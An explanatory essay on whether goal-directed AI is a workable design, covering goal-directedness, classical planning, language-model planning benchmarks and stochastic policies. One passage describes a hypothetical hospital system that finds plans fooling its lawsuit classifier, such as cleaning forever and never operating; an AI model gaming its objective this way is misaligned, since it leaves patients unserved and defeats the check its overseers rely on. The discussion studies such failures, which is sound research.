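# Is goal-directed AI a workable design when the most successful systems are statistical?

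## The argument against goal-directed AI and the terms it uses

Goal-directed AI selects its actions for what they contribute to some outcome, such as winning a game or getting a parcel to a desk. For decades, many researchers tried to build it directly by writing a goal into a program and having the program work out how to reach it. Today's most widely used AI systems were developed differently. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, trained further. A neural network is a large formula whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data instead of set by a programmer. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers.

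Some people conclude from this history that building AI to pursue goals was a mistake.

### The argument

Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. The AI systems that succeeded across many kinds of task are statistical and stochastic. They estimate probabilities from large amounts of data, and chance plays a part in what they put out.
2. Explicit goal-directed designs failed outside narrow settings such as board games, despite decades of effort. (An explicit goal-directed design is a system with a written goal or objective that it consults while running, choosing actions by their predicted effect on that goal.)
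3. A statistical, stochastic system does not pursue a goal. It produces likely output.
4. Therefore goal-directed AI is not a workable architecture.

The third premise matters more than it seems to, because without it someone could reply that the statistical systems are the goal-directed AI that finally worked.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the closest published argument to this one in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They write that large models made remarkable progress "unlike more agentive systems", that these models "simply sample and generate text and images", and that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents. They class language models with markets, libraries and print, as ways for people to use what other people have worked out. But they stop well before the fourth step. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not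 model a changing world and act on it, since human brains do.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of training by trial and reward, accepts the third premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that language models have no substantive goal because predicting text does not change the world. Since he also thinks that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", he concludes that language models are the dead end. The premise that these models lack goals therefore can't settle which approach to back. The argument depends entirely on the historical record in the first two premises and on what "goal-directed" means there.

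### The vocabulary, with a delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around an office building is an *agent*, a system that acts over many steps and sees the result of each before choosing the next. If it finds the lift door shut, it takes that into account in choosing what to do next. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In front of the shut lift, the policy might give a probability of 0.8 to waiting and 0.2 to taking the ramp. A policy with probabilities like these is *stochastic*, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. If every probability is 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic.

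*Reward* is the score the engineers give the robot at each step, say −1 for each minute on the move and +10 for handing over the parcel. *Return* is the total reward over the task, so a six-minute delivery has a return of 10 − 6 = 4. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more likely when higher reward followed them. If deliveries by the ramp keep earning more than deliveries by the lift, training raises that 0.2.

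The robot could also work out its route before moving. For that it needs a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts the results of an action (the lift takes four minutes at lunchtime, the ramp takes two). *Search* is comparing possible sequences of actions before choosing one. A *classical planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a described start ("parcel in the post room") to a described goal ("parcel on desk 14"). The same robot could use a language model to turn "take this to Maria on the third floor" into text that other software converts into movements.

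A robot can have a policy without doing any search. More generally, as AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), an algorithm can select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) calls the two approaches direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser computes each answer when it is needed, by searching for whatever scores best in that situation. An amortised optimiser uses a mapping from situations to answers that it has already learned. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. Millidge counts almost all of contemporary machine learning as amortised. "Amortised" is a more exact word than "statistical" for the first premise, and it doesn't refer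 to chance.

### Two players that make the same moves

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses an example to show why watching a system succeed is not enough to establish that it has a goal.

Two programs play noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm. It runs through every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, down to the end of each possible game, and scores the endings: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Then it works backwards, assuming that the opponent always picks what is worst for it, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. The other program is a giant lookup table with a stored move for every position. (Not all that giant, as Shah concedes. Nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards.)

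Suppose someone filled in the table by running minimax once on each position and recording the move it chose. The two programs would then compute the same function from ordinary boards to moves, so a million more games against human opponents would not reveal a difference between them.

If the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, minimax still plays as well as anyone can. It takes the rules of the game as an input, so the scores at the ends of its simulated games swap signs and its preferred moves change accordingly. The table does not take the rules as an input, so when it has two crosses in line and the third square is empty, it still fills the square and loses. Shah suggests that calling a system goal-directed amounts to saying that we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve the goal.

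The new circumstance has to be one in which pursuing the goal and repeating the habit lead to different actions. A new opponent under the old rules would not be enough. For the delivery robot, the test is to block its usual corridor. A robot with a map and a search routine takes the ramp instead, while a robot with a stored list of turns drives into the barrier. Failure is harder to interpret than success, since a robot might stop at the barrier because its map is bad, which is a different defect from having no goal.

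Shah argues that search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness, so looking for a search routine in the code would not replace the test. Humans pursue goals without any goal "baked into the brain" that they use to pick actions, and a program that searches its options for one beginning with the letter A hardly has a goal. Belrose and Pope (2024) give a better example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's odds of ending in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest odds. This system has both a search and a written objective. But they argue that, with enough plans to choose from, it will find ones that fool the classifier, such as a plan to clean the operating room forever and never operate, so "minimise lawsuits"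 would be a poor guide to what the system does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine both ways of testing for goals, from behaviour and from a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They may be right about whether a system really has a goal, but we don't need to settle that to test whether an architecture works. One can name an outcome, put obstacles in the way, and count how often the system reaches it.

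### Three properties that vary separately

The third premise infers that a system has no goal because it is "statistical and stochastic", which treats three properties as one. A system is statistical if its behaviour came from training rather than from a programmer, stochastic if chance affects it while it runs, and goal-directed if it steers toward an outcome when circumstances change. Only the last is in dispute, and there are examples of every combination of the three.

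| Origin | Chance while running | Steers toward an outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | No | Yes | The minimax player |
| Hand-written | No | No | A tidying robot run by fixed IF–THEN rules |
| Hand-written | Yes | Yes | A game program that judges moves by playing out random continuations |
| Hand-written | Yes | No | A program that plays any legal move at random |
| Learned | No | Yes | A chess program that searches with a learned evaluation and always plays the top-scoring move |
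| Learned | No | No | An image classifier |
| Learned | Yes | Yes | A language model that retries and changes tack until a piece of software passes its tests |
| Learned | Yes | No | A language model continuing a random web page |

The tidying robot comes from Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. It consists of a huge number of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north", and Grace expects that it could tidy a house reliably. Nothing in the robot is working toward tidiness, so, as with the lookup table, there is no reason to expect it to find new ways to get there. The seventh row is the one people will dispute. A definition can't rule out that such systems hold up well against obstacles, so how well they do has to be measured.

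The role of chance is the easiest part of the argument to separate from the question of goals. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that random selection from a learned distribution is not agency, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". But Keshet is asking whether language models can bear moral responsibility, which requires commitments that a system can own and answer for. A thermostat has no such commitments and still keeps a room at 20 degrees. Keshet also lists greedy decoding as a way to generate text, where the software always takes the most probable next piece. Switching a model from random to greedy decoding makes it deterministic, apart from small irregularities in the computation, without changing its weights. Nobody would say that the switch had given it a goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) correctly says that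 sampling affects which response appears but supplies no objective. Chance doesn't have to remove an objective either. A minimax player that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good moves is stochastic, but it still never loses at noughts and crosses.

### Four places for the goal

One reader of Shah's essay objected that the lookup table does involve a goal, that of whoever made it. Shah agreed that something had picked out that behaviour from all the possible ones, and that it need not be inside the machine. So anyone who asks whether a system "has a goal" also has to ask where that goal is.

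The goal of a delivery robot could be in at least four places. It is in the program if an engineer writes "parcel on desk 14" into a planner, and in the training signal if the engineer instead rewards successful deliveries during training. Training may also leave something inside the network that works as a target. Or the goal may be in an instruction, such as "take this to Maria", that someone types. Grace pointed out, about an argument for expecting dangerous AI, that separate appeals to goal-directedness need not refer to the same concept. People arguing that goal-directed AI can't work can also mistake different concepts for the same one.

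On the training-signal reading, the third premise is close to false. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a first stage minimises the error in predicting the next piece of text and later stages reward answers people prefer, all changing the same weights. Sutton's reply, that predicting text is not a goal because it influences nothing, has some force against the first stage but less against the later ones. When Patel brought up models that solve Olympiad mathematics, Sutton allowed that they can have a goal there, to find the proof. Still, a finished system does not necessarily use the objective it was trained on. Millidge says that an amortised agent repeats and generalises the behaviour that was rewarded before, and the robot may be doing only that.

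It is much harder to say whether the network learns anything more than habits. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped while the rest of the network stayed the same. The network would have to keep information that is useless for its present task in case it was given another goal. They prefer to treat goals as patterns in behaviour. But that view doesn't help the third premise, because it implies that a network that models goal-pursuing behaviour well can itself be usefully described as pursuing a similar goal. Here, *learned goal pursuit* means behaviour that steers toward an outcome despite obstacles and comes from training rather than being written into the program. Evidence of such behaviour reveals little about where the goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* notes that the same behaviour is also consistent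 with an objective supplied entirely from outside the model, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of what drives a system as systems grow more capable. The failures of hand-written planners have no bearing on learned goal pursuit, because its goals are not written by hand.

The instruction is the most mundane of the four places and probably the one that matters most in use. Lin explains that software treats some of the model's text as actions, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's next input. Predicting text then amounts to a policy over actions, though the predictor itself has not changed. GeneGPT, one system Lin cites, gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between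 0.00 and 0.44. The comparison is across different models, so not all of the gap is due to the tools. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as reactive, responding to prompts without stable goals from one interaction to the next. This limitation would be tolerable in a delivery robot, which needs no goals between deliveries but must keep following an instruction such as "take this to Maria" when the lift is out of order.

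The remaining case is a goal written into the program, and here the second premise has real support. Millidge reports that direct search is extremely effective in narrow, known domains such as board games, but works much less well where there are very many possible situations and actions, where outcomes are partly random, or where the system can observe only part of what is going on. An office building at lunchtime has all of these features. Millidge also writes that the gap is closing, mostly through hybrids in which a learned policy suggests promising actions and search then chooses among them. On this reading, the premises give some reason to doubt that a written goal plus search will be enough by itself in an open-ended setting. The fourth step is a much stronger claim, because it also rules out goals that come from training or instruction, and the record of hand-written planners contains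 no evidence about those.

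## Programs that search for a plan to reach a written goal

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early program that worked towards a written goal. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS worked by *means-ends analysis*. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the situation did not yet allow the operation, GPS set a smaller goal of making it possible and applied the same steps to that goal.

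The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggested. Newell spent much of the following decades working on the "limitations and inflexibilities" of GPS and its sister programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), a memoir of his career. The program's strategy, means-ends analysis, has lasted better, and *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) applies it to large language models (LLMs).

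### STRIPS, with a truck and a parcel

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wanted a robot that could find its way between rooms and push boxes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the planning program they wrote for it, and most later planners inherited that program's way of describing a problem. A situation, or *state*, is a list of facts that are true. An action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it), a list of facts it deletes, and a list of facts it adds. The goal is also a list of facts.

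Three actions are enough for a small delivery company with one truck, if there is a road between every pair of cities:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck at X | Truck at X | Truck at Y |
| Load parcel P at X | Truck at X, P at X | P at X | P in truck |
| Unload parcel P at X | Truck at X, P in truck | P in truck | P at X |

Suppose the truck is in Turin, a parcel is in Milan, and the goal is "parcel at Rome". Means-ends analysis starts from this missing fact and finds the only action that adds it, "unload at Rome", which requires the parcel to be in the truck and the truck to be in Rome. Loading the parcel requires the truck to be in Milan, and it can drive there from Turin immediately. After loading, the truck is still in Milan, so the program adds the drive to Rome. The finished plan is to drive to Milan, load the parcel, drive to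 Rome and unload it.

The order in which the program works on its smaller goals matters. If it had started with "truck at Rome", it would have sent the truck there empty and then had to send it back to Milan for the parcel, undoing the goal it had just achieved. This wastes only a trip when there is one parcel, but with many parcels and a truck of limited size, steps towards one goal can keep undoing another. The program then has to compare alternatives instead of fixing differences one at a time.

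Planning researchers now usually write such descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file, the *domain*, defines the kinds of objects and the actions. Another describes a particular task by listing the parcels, the starting point and the goal. The planner contains nothing about trucks, so the same program can plan for lifts or satellites if someone supplies the files.

### Why the search needs a guide

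With 10 cities, one truck and 20 parcels, the truck can be in 10 places and each parcel in 11, because a parcel can be in any city or in the truck. That makes 10 × 11²⁰ states, about 7 × 10²¹. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need more than 200,000 years to examine them all.

Planners avoid this with a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way to use one, greedy best-first search. The program keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the one with the lowest estimate and generates every state that one action can produce from it. If one of these satisfies the goal, the program stops. Otherwise, it adds the new ones to the queue and repeats the process.

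A good estimate for the truck can be very simple. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give one for a lift that carries passengers, and it carries over to the truck directly:

estimate = 2 × (parcels waiting) + (parcels aboard) + (other cities the truck must still visit)

Parcels already at their destinations add nothing to the estimate. A waiting parcel needs loading and unloading, a parcel aboard needs only unloading, and each city on the list needs at least one drive. For the single parcel in Milan, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which equals the length of the plan. For 20 waiting parcels whose pick-ups and deliveries involve all nine other cities, it is 40 + 0 + 9 = 49.

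This estimate never exceeds the number of actions still needed, because no action lowers it by more than one and it is zero at the goal. Researchers call such an estimate an *admissible* heuristic. A* search always explores the state with the lowest sum of actions taken so far and estimated actions remaining. With an admissible heuristic, it returns a shortest plan if it finishes.

There are too many states (7 × 10²¹) to check every one, but that doesn't make the delivery problem hard. The truck could fetch and deliver the parcels one at a time, with at most four actions for each, so a plan of 80 actions or fewer always exists, and a few lines of code could produce it. The difficult part is getting a program with no built-in knowledge of trucks to find this method from the files.

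### What went wrong

Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The "complete" problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody knows a method that solves them all quickly. A program can limit the memory it needs for planning by trying each possible halfway state, checking the two halves of the plan separately, and reusing the same memory for both. The search can still take extremely long, since the shortest plan may have exponentially many steps.

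Simplifying the actions does little to make planning easier. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, the size of "load" in the table above. Bylander found only a few easy cases. In one, each action has a single effect and no precondition requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks on a table fits this case. In another, actions have no preconditions at all, and this was the only easy case that looked readily solvable by means-ends analysis. Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still builds on them.

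But this is a weak argument against explicit goals in particular. The theorem concerns the hardest problems that the language can express, while the truck problem is easy. Bylander also set aside heuristic methods, which solve most cases efficiently but leave some unsolved. More importantly, the limit applies whatever method is used. Bylander notes that it holds whether the planner deliberates or reacts, and even if it doesn't represent actions explicitly, so a neural network given the same problems would face the same limit.

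The *frame problem* is how to describe what an action does not change. Before STRIPS, Cordell Green had built a system that treated planning as proving a theorem. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note written before the program was complete, explains that Green's system needed explicit statements that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. It then might have to prove, after every move, that a particular box had not moved. For a plan of 80 steps with 20 parcels, that could mean 1,600 proofs that a parcel had not moved. Fikes and Nilsson instead adopted the convention that an action's description names only the facts it changes, and the program assumes that everything else stays the same.

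The convention removes the need to list everything an action leaves unchanged, but it relies on whoever writes the description to include every effect. If a badly stacked parcel falls off when the truck brakes, the description of "drive" is missing an effect, and the program cannot discover the omission by reasoning correctly from the file.

Even specialists leave mistakes in these files. While testing their system, Pereira and colleagues found one in the training material of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The file for a task about robots painting a floor listed one tile as both occupied by a robot and clear, so the rules allowed a second robot to drive onto the same tile. The organisers have since fixed it. An office is much harder to describe than a floor with a few dozen tiles, because the writer would have to account for things like doors that stick and colleagues who borrow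 the trolley.

Classical planning also assumes that actions always have the stated effect, that the program can observe the whole state, and that nothing else changes. Fikes and Nilsson distinguished the operator, which changes a description during planning, from the routine that moves the robot. A road can close after the program plans a route but before the robot travels it. The program can then plan again from the new state, which works if planning is fast compared with the rate of change and the robot detects the closure. If either condition fails, the robot carries out a plan that was valid only for the earlier state.

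### Brooks's robots without a central plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought better planners would not fix this. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued for dropping the central model and the plan altogether. His robots consisted of layers that ran in parallel, each connecting sensors directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. If someone walked into the robot's path, the first layer reacted to the person without waiting for a planner or relying on an out-of-date map. Brooks reports that a series of these machines operated without supervision in ordinary offices, the kind of place where hand-written models had done badly.

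Brooks's position was less extreme than its reputation. He allowed partial models of the world, but he ruled out "explicit representations of goals within the machine". *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, quotes this reply to critics who thought he wanted no internal model of any kind.

A delivery round seems hard to run on those terms. A robot in Turin may need to drive to Milan because of a parcel its sensors can't detect, and its destination changes with each order. It could store where the parcels are and where each must go. Brooks might have accepted the parcel locations as a partial model, but the list of destinations looks very much like an explicit goal. Layers of reflexes are good at moving a robot through a crowded corridor, but they don't decide which corridor to take or why.

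*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed studying complete agents in software environments such as operating systems and databases, which are cheaper to work with. Many of the difficulties that Brooks emphasised are milder there. For example, a program can read a directory's contents without interpreting a blurred camera image.

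Brooks's work is mixed evidence for the argument that goal-directed AI has failed. It supports the complaint that combining a written goal with a central plan produced poor robots. But his robots' control layers were also written by hand and used no statistics, so his work doesn't support the idea that statistical systems were the alternative.

### Where classical planners do work

The objections above have less force when people know the rules completely and can check whether the goal has been reached. Chen and colleagues say that automatic planning at scale is needed in parcel logistics and in planning activities for planetary rovers, which have little contact with Earth. From 2004 onwards, NASA's ground staff used a planning program called MAPGEN to draw up each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. MAPGEN had to deal with timing, which plain STRIPS cannot express,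 and people could adjust its plans before they were sent to Mars. A planner suits this work well because engineers built the rover and know what its instruments do, and a day's plan can wait a few hours for approval.

Video games are another good fit, because their rules are already in code. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) comes from Filuta AI, a company that applies planning to game testing. Testers describe what they want to check in informal English, a language model turns the description into a PDDL goal, and a classical planner can then look for a way to reach it. The paper compares six models, all of which translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, with the best at 96%. The remaining errors matter because a planner will search for a way to reach a mistranslated goal just as efficiently as a correct one.

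*Planner Museum*, by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, notes that the International Planning Competition has run since 1998. The competition compares general planners, which solve many of its tasks without having seen them before. Explicit planning often works on problems that someone has described fully and correctly, so it is too broad to say that it does not work in practice. For other problems, the main obstacle is getting such a description.

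### The finding that language models could not plan

When language models began to write fluent instructions, researchers asked whether they could do a planner's job directly. In early tests, Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues gave models problems from PlanBench, a collection that includes Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. The models failed most of the Blocksworld problems, though none had more than five blocks. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models could help a planner, for example by suggesting heuristics, but could not produce correct plans on their own because they lacked an internal model of the world.

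Mystery Blocksworld is the Blocksworld puzzle with its names disguised, which makes no difference to a classical planner. *LLMs Still Can't Plan* reports that a classical planner solved every disguised problem, while language models struggled even on small ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy fell as plans got longer.

Other groups found much the same. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems in five domains. The two best models solved 63.4% of them, while the classical planner Fast Downward missed only two problems. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote that language models "fail to plan reliably", even when given a detailed definition of the task.

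### The contest on 360 new tasks

The same three researchers, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, then ran the most careful comparison so far and got the opposite result. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), they generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Many of the tasks were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and some needed plans of more than a thousand steps.

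Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write and run a planner. A separate program called VAL checked every action in every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest classical planner in the comparison and a winner at the 2023 competition, solved 234. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a widely used older planner, which solved 204. OpenAI's models had improved quickly. The earlier GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

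The researchers also replaced every name of an action, object or relation with random letters, as in Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 tasks, still close to Scorpion Maidu's score. GPT-5's score fell further, from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1's fell to zero.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
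| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes in a maze | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
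| Total (360) | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Its lead comes mostly from making sandwiches and tightening nuts, where a solution repeats the same short pattern many times. In Rovers, which involves coordinating up to 29 vehicles, it solved about half as many tasks as the planner. Classical planners also vary by domain, so choosing the best of the three for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, compared with 247 for the same choice among the seven language models. With one attempt per task, Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks out of 360 could easily shrink or reverse on another run, so it is safer to describe Gemini and Scorpion Maidu as about level than to say Gemini is ahead.

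Gemini may have relied partly on recalling the familiar puzzles behind the random letters. Its visible reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, including Sokoban and Transport. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks in them, respectively, than before the names were disguised, so recognition can't explain much of its performance in those four domains.

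The systems differ much more in the computing resources they need than in the number of tasks they solve. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and often needed only seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy for the same work. Gemini also generated much more text on the scrambled tasks before answering, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

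A language model also lacks the guarantees of a classical planner. A classical planner's plans are valid by construction, and many such planners will eventually find a plan if one exists. A language model may return a plan with an impossible step, or nothing useful for a solvable task. VAL caught the invalid plans here, and checking a plan is far easier than finding one, so this weakness is manageable wherever a correct description exists to check against. The language model's plans were also not necessarily short. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there. This strategy, which also makes Bylander's version of the puzzle easy, always works but can waste many moves.

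This result supports fairly limited conclusions. A statistical model can do the job of an explicit planner on fully described problems, so statistical systems can plan. The result also weakens the case that a machine needs a hand-written search to reach a written goal. It doesn't show that explicit planners fail, since Scorpion Maidu did nearly as well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Neither side had to do the hardest part of the old problem, writing down every relevant fact and effect, because people had already done that in the PDDL files both sides received.

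### Later results

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the block-stacking comparison in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) by giving Gemini 3 Pro tasks with more and more blocks to retrieve and stack. LAMA and an A* planner could not get much past around 25 target blocks, while Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100. Gemini's reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens per step of the plan, which suggests that it was working through a procedure one step at a time.

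In the series with many target blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the tasks and found a shortest plan for only 21%, although the paper describes it as tracking the shortest possible plans "with near-perfect precision". The classical planners also had just 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the earlier contest. The tasks have a simple structure, in which the solver uncovers each target block and then stacks the targets in order. Bohnet and colleagues calculate the shortest plan length with a one-line formula. Like the delivery round, these problems are too large for a general search, but a solver that spots the pattern has little to search for. Gemini spotted it even when the researchers rewrote the blocks as an abstract graph, which is impressive for a text predictor. It is less clear how well it would plan without such a pattern.

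*MindTopo* (2026) uses spatial puzzles to test reasoning about shapes and connections. On the planning tasks at the easy level, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 81.87% and humans scored 99.87%. Across all levels, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.80% on planning, the best of the models tested.

In *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026), language models handled larger problems far better when they wrote a formal description for a solver than when they wrote the plan themselves. Some models using a solver kept perfect accuracy on Blocksworld problems with up to 10¹⁶⁵ states. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, argue that the field should go further and have language models generate the planners, so that solving each new task needs little or no help from the model. Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers behind the 360-task contest, said in a talk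 at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice", because having it build parts of a planner is faster and cheaper.

In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly improve small Python programs, each of which solves any task in one domain. The programs averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality, against 0.93 for the best classical planners. They cost an average of $1.82 per domain to produce and solved new tasks in about half a second each.

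Pereira and colleagues sought guarantees as well as speed. In LeanPlan, a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol studies a domain and writes a heuristic for it, along with a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the number of steps left to the goal. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model. A* search then uses the heuristic on new tasks without calling the model again, and its plans are guaranteed to be as short as possible. On 900 tasks from the competition domains, LeanPlan solved 281, while Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three new domains that had never been public, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Scorpion needs no preparation for a new domain, while LeanPlan's agent had studied each of these beforehand.

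LeanPlan still fully qualifies as an explicit goal-directed design. Human experts used to have to write a heuristic like the truck's for each domain, but in LeanPlan a statistical model wrote it.

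## Whether randomness rules out pursuing a goal

A stochastic system can still pursue a goal, though opponents of goal-directed AI cite randomness as a reason to doubt this. A simple example is a minimax player that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good moves, although the coin toss never affects how well it does. In many other systems, chance does affect performance and sometimes improves it.

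### When the best policy is a random one

A stochastic policy has an *expected return*, the average of its possible returns weighted by their probabilities. It maximises expected return if no other policy has a higher average, even though it chooses actions partly by chance.

Still, many problems don't require randomness. Suppose the delivery robot can observe everything that bears on its next choice, and the building doesn't change in response to the robot's habits. Taking the lift gives an expected return of 3, and taking the ramp gives 4. A robot that takes the ramp with probability *p*, and otherwise the lift, has an expected return of 3 + *p*, which is highest when *p* = 1. Mixing two actions gives a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the larger value. The same reasoning applies in every situation the robot can reach, so a fully observed problem with finitely many situations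 and actions always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any stochastic one.

Random choices can help when the robot can't see everything. Suppose two junctions look identical to its camera, but the lift is on the left at one and on the right at the other, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end and back to the junction. A robot with no memory that always turns left will never reach the lift from the second junction, while one that tosses a coin needs two attempts on average. Remembering the last turn would work better still, so the coin only makes up for missing information here.

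Memory can't replace randomness against an opponent who learns. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, the matcher's average winnings are 2*p* − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when the opponent shows tails. An opponent who has worked out *p* picks whichever is worse for the matcher, so the matcher averages −|2*p* − 1|. Always showing heads loses a dollar a round, and showing heads 60% of the time loses 20 cents. Only an even coin flip loses nothing on average, so a player who wants to avoid being exploited has to be unpredictable. Game theorists call a policy that randomizes in this way a *mixed strategy*.

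Poker offers a practical example. In a simplified hand, the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance at 200. If a share *b* of these bets are bluffs, calling earns 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) on average, which is zero when *b* = 1/3. If the player bluffs less often than that, the opponent should fold every time, and the strong hands win nothing extra; if the player bluffs more often, the opponent should call every time. The player should therefore bluff on one bet in three, and choose when at random, because an opponent could learn a pattern.

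Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It computed mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each possible action, and drew its actions at random from them. Its written objective was to win chips, and it kept using that objective in its calculations during play. Libratus was explicitly goal-directed, and it would have played worse without randomness.

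### Temperature

Poker programs calculate how random to be. A more common method is the *softmax* policy, which makes better actions more likely without ever ruling out the others:

probability of an action ∝ exp(*Q*/*T*)

*Q* is the action's estimated return, and *T*, the *temperature*, controls how much differences in *Q* matter. To get probabilities, the program divides each action's exponential, e^(*Q*/*T*), by the sum of all of them. If two actions have estimated returns of 1.0 and 0.8 and the temperature is 0.1, the exponentials are e¹⁰ and e⁸. The first is e² ≈ 7.4 times the second, so the policy picks the better action 7.4/8.4 ≈ 88% of the time.

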